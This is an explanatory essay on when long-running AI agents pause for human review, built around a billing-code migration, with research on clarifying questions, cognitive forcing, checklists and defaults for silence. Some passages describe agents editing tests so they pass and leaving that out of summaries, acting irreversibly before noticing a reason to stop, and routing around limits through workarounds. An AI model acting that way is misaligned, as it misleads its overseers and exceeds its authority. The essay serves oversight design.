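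Benchmarks can test this more directly, because their designers know what information is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could already solve. They then removed necessary facts from each task, made others ambiguous or added contradictions, leaving three to five gaps that an agent couldn't fill by guessing. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions that addressed one of the gaps.

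With full information, the four models tested solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask for missing information, they solved 4% to 24%. Some made confident assumptions without detecting that anything was missing. Others recognised that they were uncertain but still got the task wrong, or asked questions too broad to be useful.

The benchmark also scores the questions themselves. Precision, *P*, is the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall, *R*, is the share of gaps the agent asks about. The score combines them:

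*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An agent can look careful simply by asking about everything. If it finds four of five gaps by asking fifty questions, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its F1 score is 14.5%.

One result supports pausing partway through a run as well as reviewing the plan. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task. Most of the gaps became visible only after the work had started. The half-cent problem is a gap of this kind.

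Newer models do much better. In the live ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, GPT-5.4 scores about 10%, while GPT-6 Astra scores 65%, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77% and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, scores 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% in this ranking but scored 24% in the original paper, so changes in the testing may explain some of the improvement. But they can't easily explain why Fable 5.2 scores twice as high as Opus 4.6 in the same ranking. Training may have contributed, since Trinh and colleagues showed that rewarding a smaller model for well-aimed questions improved both its questions and its success rate, even on a type of task it hadn't trained on.

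But every task in this benchmark has gaps, so the success rates don't show whether an agent leaves people alone when it has all it needs. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has two versions of each of its 263 tasks, differing in a single detail. The agent should complete one version, while the other contains a reason to refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

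The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Stronger models may do better now. Some agents noticed the reason to stop only after doing something irreversible. For example, an agent might cancel a flight and then find it couldn't book the replacement. An agent's own doubt is therefore a poor substitute for a rule in the harness that stops it before such actions.

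### When an answer still helps

An agent can ask a good question too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from 84 task descriptions and supplied it at different points in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on the set of tasks where timing mattered most.

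| When the agent got the missing information | Unclear goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Learning the real goal 10% of the way through a run was almost as useful as learning it at the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that a missing data source is still worth supplying until about halfway. The figures only weakly support this, since the 36% for supplying it at that point is barely above the 33% for never supplying it.

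A late pause can be useful for checking whether the work meets a requirement, even if it comes too late for a change of direction. In the paper's programming tasks, when the agent was missing a rule it had to follow, supplying the rule 90% of the way through still raised success from 56% to 68%. This result contradicts the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none.

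The tasks in the table took only 6 to 20 actions, so a tenth of the way through meant the first or second action. This suggests asking any question about the goal at the beginning, which fits the idea of starting with short intervals and lengthening them. But we can't tell from such short runs whether the equivalent point in a twelve-hour migration is ten minutes or an hour in.

When the models decided for themselves when to ask, they didn't choose the best times. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. Their first questions came, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models date from late 2025, and the much better recent scores on HiL-Bench may mean that newer models also ask earlier.

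### Do models persist with failing plans?

An agent might also see that a run is going badly and continue because of the work it has already done. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted Staw's investment experiment for o4-mini, an OpenAI model. The model split $20 million between two divisions of a company, one of which had received an earlier investment.

When that investment had gone badly, the model gave the same division $4.65 million if it had made the first choice itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. People in Staw's experiment did the opposite and invested more when they were responsible for the failure.

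The results changed when two instances of the model discussed the decision. They escalated their commitment in 99.2% of trials when they were equals, and in 46.2% when one was in charge and the other advised. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years and owned stock options tied to it. It gave that division 69% of the money on average. Since the executive had personal reasons to favour the division, the model may have been playing the part rather than showing a sunk-cost effect.

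In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model, whereas people showed an effect of about 35 percentage points. The result held for both textbook and newly invented scenarios.

These results are moderately encouraging for using a model to judge whether a run should continue, but both studies used short scenarios. An agent seven hours into a migration has a long record of its own work in its context, which might affect its judgment in ways these tests can't show. A cautious approach would be to ask a fresh instance whether to continue, and to show it the goal, the costs and the current state of the work. Given the results for paired models, a panel of agents may not judge better than one.

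### Choosing the triggers before the run

People who delegate long tasks often want to set the triggers in advance. In the study by Petridis and colleagues, roughly half of the 16 professionals included conditions for when the AI should check in as they drafted its instructions. One wanted it to wait for approval of the search criteria before starting a literature search. Another asked for a progress document every 24 hours. Some hoped that check-ins would slow the AI down enough for them to keep up with it.

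Petridis and colleagues propose that the AI suggest likely milestones and ambiguities before it starts, and that the person choose which ones justify a check-in. Participants wanted control without constant management, so check-ins would have to be infrequent and easy to deal with. The proposal is untested. Participants wrote their instructions without running them, so they never experienced the interruptions they had asked for. They also all worked at the researchers' company.

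Combining triggers can easily produce too many pauses. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested one remedy, an interruption budget, with eight models on customer-service tasks. Each question counted as one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to another if it was avoidable. Limiting the agents to between one and three questions per task reduced the attention used by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the task score they earned with unlimited questions. The users were simulated, but when human judges compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they agreed with the attention measure about three-quarters of the time.

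The budget covered only optional questions, not exchanges that company policy required. The same distinction would suit the migration, because an agent that has used up its questions should still have to stop before it changes the invoices.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) offers a more general way to decide whether to ask a question. Its model adds up four burdens: the delay until the task is finished, the agent's own searching, the interruption from each question, and the time a person spends on each answer. If the agent can probably find the rounding rule in the company's documents within a few minutes, searching adds less to the total than asking. The model counts an interruption even if the agent withdraws the question before anyone answers, so asking first and searching afterwards still adds to the total.

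For the billing migration, the owner might choose four rules:

- Always stop before changing the invoices table or putting the new code live.
- Stop once the first five files pass their original tests.
- After ten files, stop if the average cost per file rises above $8.
- Stop after four hours without any other pause.

The second rule would bring the owner back after about an hour, while a misunderstanding about the goal is still easy to fix. The last rule is a backstop, and restarting its four-hour timer after every pause avoids asking the owner twice in quick succession. The finance department's decision would not directly trigger any of the rules. To cover that case, the company could link each run to a project and pause the run automatically when someone cancels the project.

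### Legal and official guidance

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use and intervene or stop them. It doesn't set a schedule of pauses. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an ordinary migration of billing code would probably fall outside it.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that agents may need three kinds of oversight under this article: reviewing actions afterwards, monitoring and intervening while they happen, and watching the system continuously. It also warns that an oversight bottleneck would give organisations a reason to oversee less. To avoid this, it proposes holding back only the work that depends on the action awaiting a decision. For example, the agent could keep converting files that don't round anything while the half-cent question is open.

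Technical guidance tends to sort actions by risk. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends letting agents take low-risk, reversible actions freely, notifying someone about medium-risk ones, and requiring approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. The middle tier is useful because it alerts a person without stopping the run. The guidance covers single actions, so it offers little help in deciding when to reconsider a whole task.

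Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate particular patterns of interaction. In its view, requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and rules should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its objection to approving every action.

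The argument is weaker against reflection points. The owner of the billing code can stop the agent at any time, but that is of little use if nothing prompts them to look. A rule could require owners to choose at least one trigger for any run longer than a few hours. This would ensure that someone had thought about when to return, without prescribing a pattern of interaction.

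## What should the person be shown and asked?

A well-timed pause achieves little if the owner of the billing code clicks "continue" without thinking. Trials in hospitals and trials where people received AI advice suggest that asking people to think carefully does little by itself. Giving them a specific task, such as making their own judgment before seeing the AI's, sometimes helps, mainly when the AI is wrong. A reflection point should therefore show the owner a few facts they can check, ask for a decision, and only then show what the agent recommends.

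### Reflection in medical diagnosis

Telling doctors to slow down has often failed to make their diagnoses more accurate. A more structured method called deliberate reflection has a better record. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes its steps:

1. Read the case and make an initial diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it and the findings that count against it.
3. List any findings that one would expect with this diagnosis but that are missing.
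4. Think of other possible diagnoses and do the same for each.

Two reviews rated deliberate reflection among the most effective and consistent ways to improve diagnosis. It had already helped in internal medicine and general practice, according to Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*.

Similar exercises can fail, though. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018), 186 students diagnosed fictional cases, either from first impressions or after a short or long guided reflection. Neither reflection made them more accurate. The students may not have known enough medicine for reflection to help, just as reflection can't supply a tax rule that the owner doesn't know.

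### The surgical checklist

A checklist prompts for specific facts instead of general reflection. The World Health Organization's checklist for operating theatres has 19 items. *Surgical checklists* reports that in early results for this checklist, deaths after major surgery fell by 47% and complications by 36%.

Later results vary widely. In Ontario, deaths fell by only 8.5% after hospitals introduced a checklist, which could be due to chance. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* contrasts this with a 23% fall in an Australian study and a 62% fall with its own adapted checklist. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* notes that deaths fell by about 37% in Scotland, with no similar improvement among patients who didn't have surgery. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety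 programme, so other measures may have contributed.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies of the checklist. One of them covered 45,591 patients in 28 European countries and found no clear relationship between countries' use of the checklist and their death rates.

The Ontario result is compatible with a small benefit from checklists, but introducing a checklist doesn't guarantee that people carry out the checks. For an agent, the harness can fill in many of the items, such as how many files pass their tests. The owner then sees only the items that need judgment and has fewer boxes to tick without thinking.

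### Deciding before seeing the AI's advice

Researchers who study AI advice call designs that make people think before they can accept a suggestion "cognitive forcing". The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion.

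When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. Forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from bad advice. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. The three forcing designs also didn't differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

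People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted or liked a system more also tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. A company that chooses its reflection points by user ratings may therefore pick the ones that encourage the least thought.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can take longer, but it doesn't always. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under time pressure were significantly faster when they saw the AI's advice at the start. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher found that radiologists who made a provisional decision first didn't spend longer on a case, but they rated the AI's advice as less useful.

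### Newer tests

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence for having people decide before they see AI advice. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. Two groups chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, with AI advice that was misleading half the time. The third group had no AI.

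| AI advice | Correct when judging first | Correct when seeing the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Good | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The difference with good advice could be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate cost. It also wasn't preregistered.

How much judging first helps overall depends on how often the advice is wrong. If the advice were misleading only one time in twenty, the figures in the table would give an overall accuracy of 64.6% for judging first and 64.8% for seeing the advice first. With a reliable agent, judging first mainly protects against the occasional bad recommendation.

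A study with a more accurate AI fits this calculation. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. Letting people request its advice, or making them decide before seeing it, didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy compared with showing the advice immediately.

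The decide-first version showed the AI's answer only when the person disagreed with it, so people got no warning when their first answer contained the same mistake as the AI's. This happened on about a quarter of the pairs the AI got wrong. Similarly, if an owner and an agent both wrongly assumed that half-cents round up, they would agree with each other, and only outside evidence, such as an old invoice, would reveal the mistake.

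Forcing methods can also fail entirely. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three forcing methods reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. The methods were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

### Questions about a plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a reflection point. The team gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving their final assessment, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in one of its steps. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

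People who answered the question about assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who answered the "what if" question, but neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked "Proceed". Participants rated the "what if" question as more helpful, although it had the worst results.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to show that the assumptions question made people less accurate than no question. This is hard to believe, because the same analysis shows people doing better on tasks with planted errors, while the raw figures show them doing worse. Both results would make sense if the analysis had accidentally counted inaccurate answers as accurate. In that case the assumptions question did help, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

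### Facts that help with the decision

In the study by Petridis and colleagues, the professional who wanted daily check-ins also asked whether anything the AI had learned that day had changed its thinking. Another wanted links to working prototypes and screen recordings, which would let them judge progress for themselves.

A reflection point should quote the owner's original statement of the goal, because after five hours of repairs, an agent asked to restate the goal may instead describe what it has been doing.

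It should also show the expected cost of finishing, here about $175, next to the amount already spent. The owner needs the amount spent only to check the run against a limit and judge whether the forecast is realistic.

Evidence is most useful when it is easy to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations stopped people from accepting wrong answers only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to 25 changed files isn't easy to check, because reading them could take all afternoon. Comparing the old and new code's results for three old invoices would take a minute.

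Warning people about an AI's errors can make them less likely to adopt its biases, as Vicente and Matute (2026) found in three experiments set in a medical context (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*). But people would probably come to ignore a standard line saying that AI can make mistakes, as they do other repeated alerts. It would be better to name a specific risk in the current run, such as two tests the agent has edited.

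### Why the agent's summary can hide the decisive step

Suppose the agent writes, "25 of 60 files converted, all tests passing, rounding now follows the new library." Every part of that could be true, but the agent has left out that it edited two tests to make them pass and chose the rounding rule without asking anyone.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* describes two problems here. The first is that a few sentences have to cover hundreds of steps and may leave out the one that mattered most. The second is that the agent that did the work also explains it, checks it and says how confident it is. If it misunderstood the rounding rule, its explanation and tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

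The paper also examined 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers. Of these, 40 clearly described how the agent's tools worked, but only 6 did so for where a person could intervene, and only 4 for whether the checks were independent of the agent. Developers may have controls they don't describe publicly, so this doesn't show that such controls are rare in practice.

The harness should therefore report what it can measure itself, such as costs, test results and edited files, rather than ask the agent. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing an agent's summary with the raw record of its actions. A second model could do this and list any decisions the summary left out, but the owner would have to remember that the second model can miss things.

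Mitchell and colleagues also raise a longer-term risk with summaries, though they don't claim to have observed it. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired reviewers approve reports that are confident and easy to skim, agents could learn to write that way.

### Continue, change or stop

It should be equally easy for the owner to continue, change or stop the work. A large "continue" button with "stop" hidden in a menu would push people towards continuing. Stopping should keep the finished work by default, so that the owner doesn't continue just to avoid losing 25 files.

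"Change" should have its own button because many objections are about how the agent is working, not whether it should work at all. That may be part of why Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people could check and steer a data analysis better when the AI divided it into goals and assumptions they could edit. For the migration, the owner could correct the line that says half-cents round up.

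A fourth option, "I can't tell yet", would help owners who lack the information to decide. People may be reluctant to admit they can't tell after seeing an AI's opinion. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in an experiment with 843 people that AI advice reduced the share of "I don't know" answers by 30 percentage points and accuracy by 17 points. This is another reason to hide the agent's recommendation until the owner has answered.

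A sensible compromise is to require a written reason only when the owner continues past a limit they set before the run. If every answer requires a reason, owners may soon be typing "looks fine", and if only stopping requires one, they will find it easier to continue. Being judged on the decision process helped in the marketing-budget experiment, and writing a reason might help too, but probably only if somebody reads it.

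Limits set in advance have the best supporting evidence, so the message should quote them word for word beside the current figures. The owner can then see whether the run has crossed one without having to work out what they originally meant.

To keep sunk costs out of the decision, the agent can ask the owner, "If someone had given you the files finished so far for free, would you pay for the remaining work?" This lets the owner ignore the money already spent while still counting what it bought. It is a better question than the popular "Would you start this task today?", which can give the wrong answer if taken literally, because a task that wasn't worth starting may still be worth finishing.

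It can also help to ask the person what would show that the agent is wrong. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* recommends this, along with thinking of at least one alternative before seeing the AI's view. The recommendation comes from a theory rather than a trial, but it resembles the steps of deliberate reflection. For the migration, one answer might be an old invoice whose total has changed, and the harness could check for that automatically.

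### Keeping reviewers attentive

Mitchell and colleagues propose measures to help people supervise agents well over months, not just at a single pause. Their position paper includes no trial, and the evidence for the measures is uneven.

| Proposal | How it could work in the migration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record a view before seeing the recommendation | The owner answers before the agent's advice appears | Several experiments, with benefits mainly when the AI is wrong |
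| Ask probing questions at important moments | "What assumption does this approval rest on?" | Unclear results from Ghosh and colleagues |
| Plant known errors | A message occasionally lists a failing file as passing | Anthropic's test measured how many planted commands people miss, but not whether planting them makes people more careful |
| Track review times and disagreement | Software notices that reviews have dropped from six minutes to one | Such patterns can show that behaviour has changed, but not why |
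| Track requests for more information | Software notices when the owner stops opening the evidence | A new proposal, with no trial reported |
| Schedule breaks and rotate reviewers | Someone else takes over the afternoon's pauses | Nurses responded more slowly late in a shift, but that study didn't test breaks or rotation |
| Separate the reviewer from those who benefit | A colleague who didn't ask for the migration decides | A simulated product launch was less likely to continue under a new decision-maker |
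| Practise the work without AI | The owner sometimes converts a file by hand | No trial reported |

Planted errors are promising because they make problems less rare. If one pause in fifty has a real problem, planting one in every tenth pause gives the owner something to find about one time in eight. People searching cluttered screens for tools did better when targets were more frequent, but it is not known whether the same would happen when people review an agent's work. The false information should appear only in the message, never in the billing code, and the software should reveal it as soon as the owner answers.

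Tracking reviewers is riskier. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. If a company requires five-minute reviews, some owners will game the rule by leaving the window open while they do something else. A shorter review also isn't necessarily worse, because owners may get faster as they learn what to check. It seems safer to show the figures only to the owner, as a prompt to take a break or ask a colleague.

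### A complete reflection point

Suppose the agent paused at nine o'clock, after its first five files, and is due to pause again four hours later. At one o'clock, the harness sends the owner the message below.

| Part | What the owner sees | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the pause | Planned pause at 13:00, four hours after the last one. The agent has stopped and saved its work. | The owner knows that this isn't an emergency. |
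| Goal | At 8:00 you wrote: "Move all the billing code to the new library and get the tests passing again." | The owner's own words can't drift during the run. |
| Progress | 25 of 60 files converted, as forecast. 23 pass their original tests. | The harness ran the original tests, so the count doesn't depend on the agent. |
| Your limit | "Stop if this has cost $150 and fewer than 25 files pass their tests." So far: $125 and 23 files. | The owner can see that the run is within the limit, but not far from it. |
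| Cost to finish | About $175 and seven hours, plus about $45 if the rounding rule below is wrong. | This is what the owner would be agreeing to spend. The $45 would cover redoing nine files. |
| What has changed | The agent edited the tests for two files. At 11:00 it decided to round half-cents up, and nine files depend on that. | These are decisions that the agent's own summary might omit. |
| What can't be undone | Nothing so far. The agent will stop before it changes the invoices table, at about 19:00. | The owner knows how long they can still stop without lasting effects. |
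| Check for yourself | Three old invoices with half-cents, chosen at random. Two totals match, and one is a cent too high. | The owner can check this in a minute without reading code. |
| First question | Has anything happened since 8:00 that could mean the company no longer needs this? | The record of the run can't answer this, and a yes could make the other questions unnecessary. |
| Second question | If someone had given you these 25 files for free, would you pay $175 to convert the rest? | The wording leaves out the money already spent. |
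| Decision | Continue, change, stop and keep the work, or I can't tell yet. | The buttons are the same size, and none is selected in advance. |
| After the decision | The agent recommends continuing. Do you want to revise your answer? If the work continues, which way should half-cents round? | The recommendation can't influence the owner's first answer, and the detailed question comes up only if it still matters. |

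Nobody has tested this message as a whole, and some of its parts have little evidence behind them. It takes a minute or two to read, but the owner should spend longer before answering. The two edited tests and the invoice that is a cent too high both need attention, so "change" is probably the right answer if the company still wants the migration. The owner could tell the agent to restore the tests and ask the accountant how to round half-cents before converting any more files that round amounts.

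The next message could start with whatever is new, such as the accountant's answer, and put unchanged lines behind a link so that the messages don't become routine.

The finance department's decision is the hardest case for the message, because finance may choose the outside billing service at one o'clock and announce it at two. An owner who answers at five past one, without knowing about the decision, would say that nothing has changed. If the company has linked the run to a project, the message could also name the person in finance responsible for it, and the owner could call them before approving another seven hours of work.

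## What should the agent do if nobody answers?

The owner can call finance before approving another seven hours of work only if they see the message. Every reflection point therefore needs a default for what the agent does if nobody answers. For most runs, a sensible default is to continue with a small, fixed amount of reversible work, then save everything and stop. If the next action is hard to undo, the agent should stop immediately.

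### Five defaults at three in the morning

Suppose the owner starts the billing migration at ten in the evening instead of eight in the morning. The agent pauses at eleven, after its first five files, and the owner approves the work and goes to bed. At three the agent pauses again. It has converted 25 of the 60 files for $125, and the owner won't see its message until eight.

| Default | What happens at three | If the owner would have continued | If the owner would have stopped |
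|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and save | The run ends, and the owner can start a new one from the 25 finished files | The owner gets the migration five hours late | Nobody loses anything |
| Wait indefinitely | The run stays open until an answer arrives | The owner waits five hours, or weeks if they miss the message | Nobody loses anything, unless a late "continue" restarts outdated work |
| Continue after a time limit | The agent waits half an hour, then carries on with everything | The owner waits half an hour longer | The company has paid about $110 for unwanted files by eight, and customers may get wrong invoices later |
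| Continue with reversible work only | The agent converts more files but leaves the invoices table alone | The owner loses little time until the reversible work runs out | The company has paid up to $125 for unwanted files by eight |
| Pass the question on | The harness phones the engineer on duty | A colleague loses sleep | The company loses money if the colleague doesn't know enough to stop the run |

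The first two defaults look identical at three, because the agent does nothing in either case. If the owner is away for longer, a run that has ended stays ended, but an open question can sit in an inbox until someone clicks "continue" without remembering what it was about.

The agent needs another default besides passing the question to a colleague, who may not answer either, or may answer but not have the authority to cancel the run. Waking someone makes more sense when waiting would do damage, for instance if the agent has left the billing system half-changed and customers can't pay.

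### When stopping is cheaper

A short calculation shows what the choice between stopping and continuing depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the owner would have stopped the run, *w* the amount the agent spends per hour, and *d* the cost to the company of an hour's delay. For each hour of silence, stopping costs (1 − *p*)*d* on average, and continuing costs *pw*. Stopping is cheaper when:

*p* > *d* / (*d* + *w*)

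The billing agent spends $25 an hour. If only one run in fifty should be stopped, stopping is cheaper than continuing only when an hour's delay costs less than about 50 cents. That may well be true at 3 a.m. If nobody needs the new code before Friday, finishing at 3 p.m. instead of 10 a.m. costs the company nothing. The owner is also more likely to want the run stopped when the agent has paused because it missed a limit. If the chance of that is one half, stopping is cheaper whenever an hour's delay costs less than $25.

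The formula includes only wasted spending, so continuing often comes out as the better choice. In this run, the agent would reach the invoices table at about nine. If the owner is ill that day and the default is to continue with everything, the agent will change the table before anyone has read the message. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the change is wrong, and correcting the invoices would cost $10,000. The expected cost of going ahead is then $200, the same as eight hours of delay at $25 an hour. Part of that cost would fall on customers, who had no say in the default.

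A fixed allowance limits the loss without leaving the agent idle all night. The owner could let the agent spend up to $50 on reversible work after a question goes unanswered. The agent would then convert ten more files, stop at five and finish at one in the afternoon, two hours earlier than if it had stopped at three. If finance had cancelled the project, the company would lose at most $50. The allowance must not renew automatically, or the agent will keep spending $50 at a time without an answer.

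The harness should decide which work counts as reversible, because an agent that is trying to finish may interpret the rule generously. For example, it might leave the invoices table alone but edit a copy and point the billing system to that copy. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, warns that agents can keep a legitimate goal but pursue it through workarounds that exceed their authority. Soto proposes that the surrounding system authorise the work again whenever the task materially changes. During an unanswered pause, the harness should therefore refuse any kind of action the owner hasn't already allowed.

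### Doing nothing ends the run

If the agent stops when nobody answers, the reflection point is a true stopping cue, like an episode ending with autoplay off, because work resumes only when the owner chooses to continue. If the agent carries on after half an hour without a reply, the owner can ignore the message and the work will continue anyway.

Stopping also protects an owner who never reconsiders the run because they have forgotten about it, changed jobs or lost interest. They will eventually stop paying for it. If the agent continued by default, they could pay for months, particularly if it is always on.

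Waiting for an answer leaves the agent idle, especially at night. An agent that starts at ten in the evening and pauses every four hours works until two, then waits until eight if nobody is awake to answer, losing six of its ten hours. Even with the pause at eleven, which moves the next one to three, it is idle for half the night.

An owner who keeps finding a stopped agent in the morning may turn the pauses off, as many Claude Code users did with permission checks. A better schedule would put the important pause just before the owner's bedtime and let the agent run longer overnight, with a firm spending limit. This risks a few more hours of error but allows a night's work.

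The delay may also make the owner reflect less. At eight, they will see that the migration is five hours late and may click "continue" faster than they would have the night before.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and they have taken different approaches to silence. The clearest rule appears in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of 27 October 2025. It required the model and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy" for complex tasks, covering three things:

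- which smaller goals the model may pursue
- which side effects are acceptable, such as spending time or money
- when the model must pause for clarification or approval

Every scope also had to include a shutdown timer. When it ran out, the model had to stop acting "until a new scope is confirmed", so it would remain stopped if nobody answered. Neither users nor developers could override this rule. In one example, the model proposes to book a business trip to London on a $4,000 budget and finish all reservations within 24 hours. OpenAI suggested recording the latest time and maximum cost in a fixed format so that software could enforce them. Any helper agents had to work within the same scope and obey the same orders to stop.

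The same passage warned against scopes so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, which could lead to approval fatigue. A long enough timer avoids that problem. But a timer doesn't test whether the work is finished or still useful, so a user who sets it to a week gets little protection on the first night.

It isn't clear whether the timer is still in force, so an owner shouldn't rely on it. OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't list the timer among the August 2026 changes. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article that compares the August and October versions in detail, doesn't mention it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, which is weak evidence that the timer survived.

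The October version adds a rule, which no user can override, that the model must cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct or stop it. According to 日本時事新聞, this includes obeying orders to pause or abandon a task. The rule is valuable, but it applies only when someone gives an order, so it doesn't cover times when nobody is available to give one, such as the middle of the night.

Two other passages are more relevant to an unanswered question. According to the newspaper, one requires "explicit and specific" permission for side effects that burden the user well beyond what the request implies or harm others beyond social norms, so silence would not count as permission. However, OpenAI moved its rule on side effects from a level that nobody can override to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports that an AI model judged it to change little in practice, given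 what users could already allow.

In the other passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that the model shouldn't treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. The passage is about helping people reflect on their choices, but it also applies well to an unanswered message. Even if the billing agent correctly predicts that the owner would approve the change to the invoices table, it still doesn't have the owner's approval.

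Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company acknowledges that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long autonomous tasks. It asks Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay, such as finding a way to ask someone, making its choices clear and reversible, and working productively in the meantime. It also asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because a pause is usually most worthwhile just before one.

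Under the constitution, Claude may also bring work to an orderly close if it notices that no human knows a process is still running, or that activity keeps growing around a question that is already settled. If it doesn't close the work, it should at least seek someone's attention before continuing.

At three in the morning, Anthropic's approach would probably have the agent convert the files that don't depend on the open question and stop before the invoices table. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the agent would do any work within its scope until the timer ran out. The timer works even if the model misjudges the situation, but it also stops runs that are going well. Anthropic's approach wastes less time, but it depends on Claude detecting that nobody is aware of the work, which is hard because an agent can't easily tell an owner who is asleep from one who has left the company.

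The two approaches are easy to combine. The model can use its judgment within a time limit that the harness enforces. The harness should enforce the limit whatever the documents require, because OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also puts more weight on good judgment in situations that instructions don't cover, but instructions can easily cover what the agent should do if nobody answers, so that needn't be left to judgment.

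This is especially useful for agents whose work has no natural end. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that take on ongoing responsibilities. Users give these agents goals and define what they may do on their own, and a separate check runs before the agents act. When users define those permissions, it is a good time to decide when they expire, too.

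### What a safe pause needs

A model can follow its instructions perfectly and still do damage if the harness, the software around it, handles the pause badly. For the migration to stop at three and resume at eight, the harness needs five things.

When the agent stops, the harness has to save the changed files, the record of the run and the list of open questions. It should also let the agent finish or undo the file it is working on, so the owner doesn't find it half converted in the morning. Any helper agents it has started must stop too. OpenAI's 2025 document recommended preparing for sudden stops by backing up before irreversible steps, doing a trial run first, and keeping a clear log of what the model did and how to reverse it.

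If the question exists only in a window on the owner's laptop, it disappears when the laptop shuts down. The harness should store it separately, with a label that ties it to the run, so that the owner can answer from a phone hours later. LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents, does roughly this. When a developer has set up storage, a paused run saves its state under an identifier and waits indefinitely for an answer.

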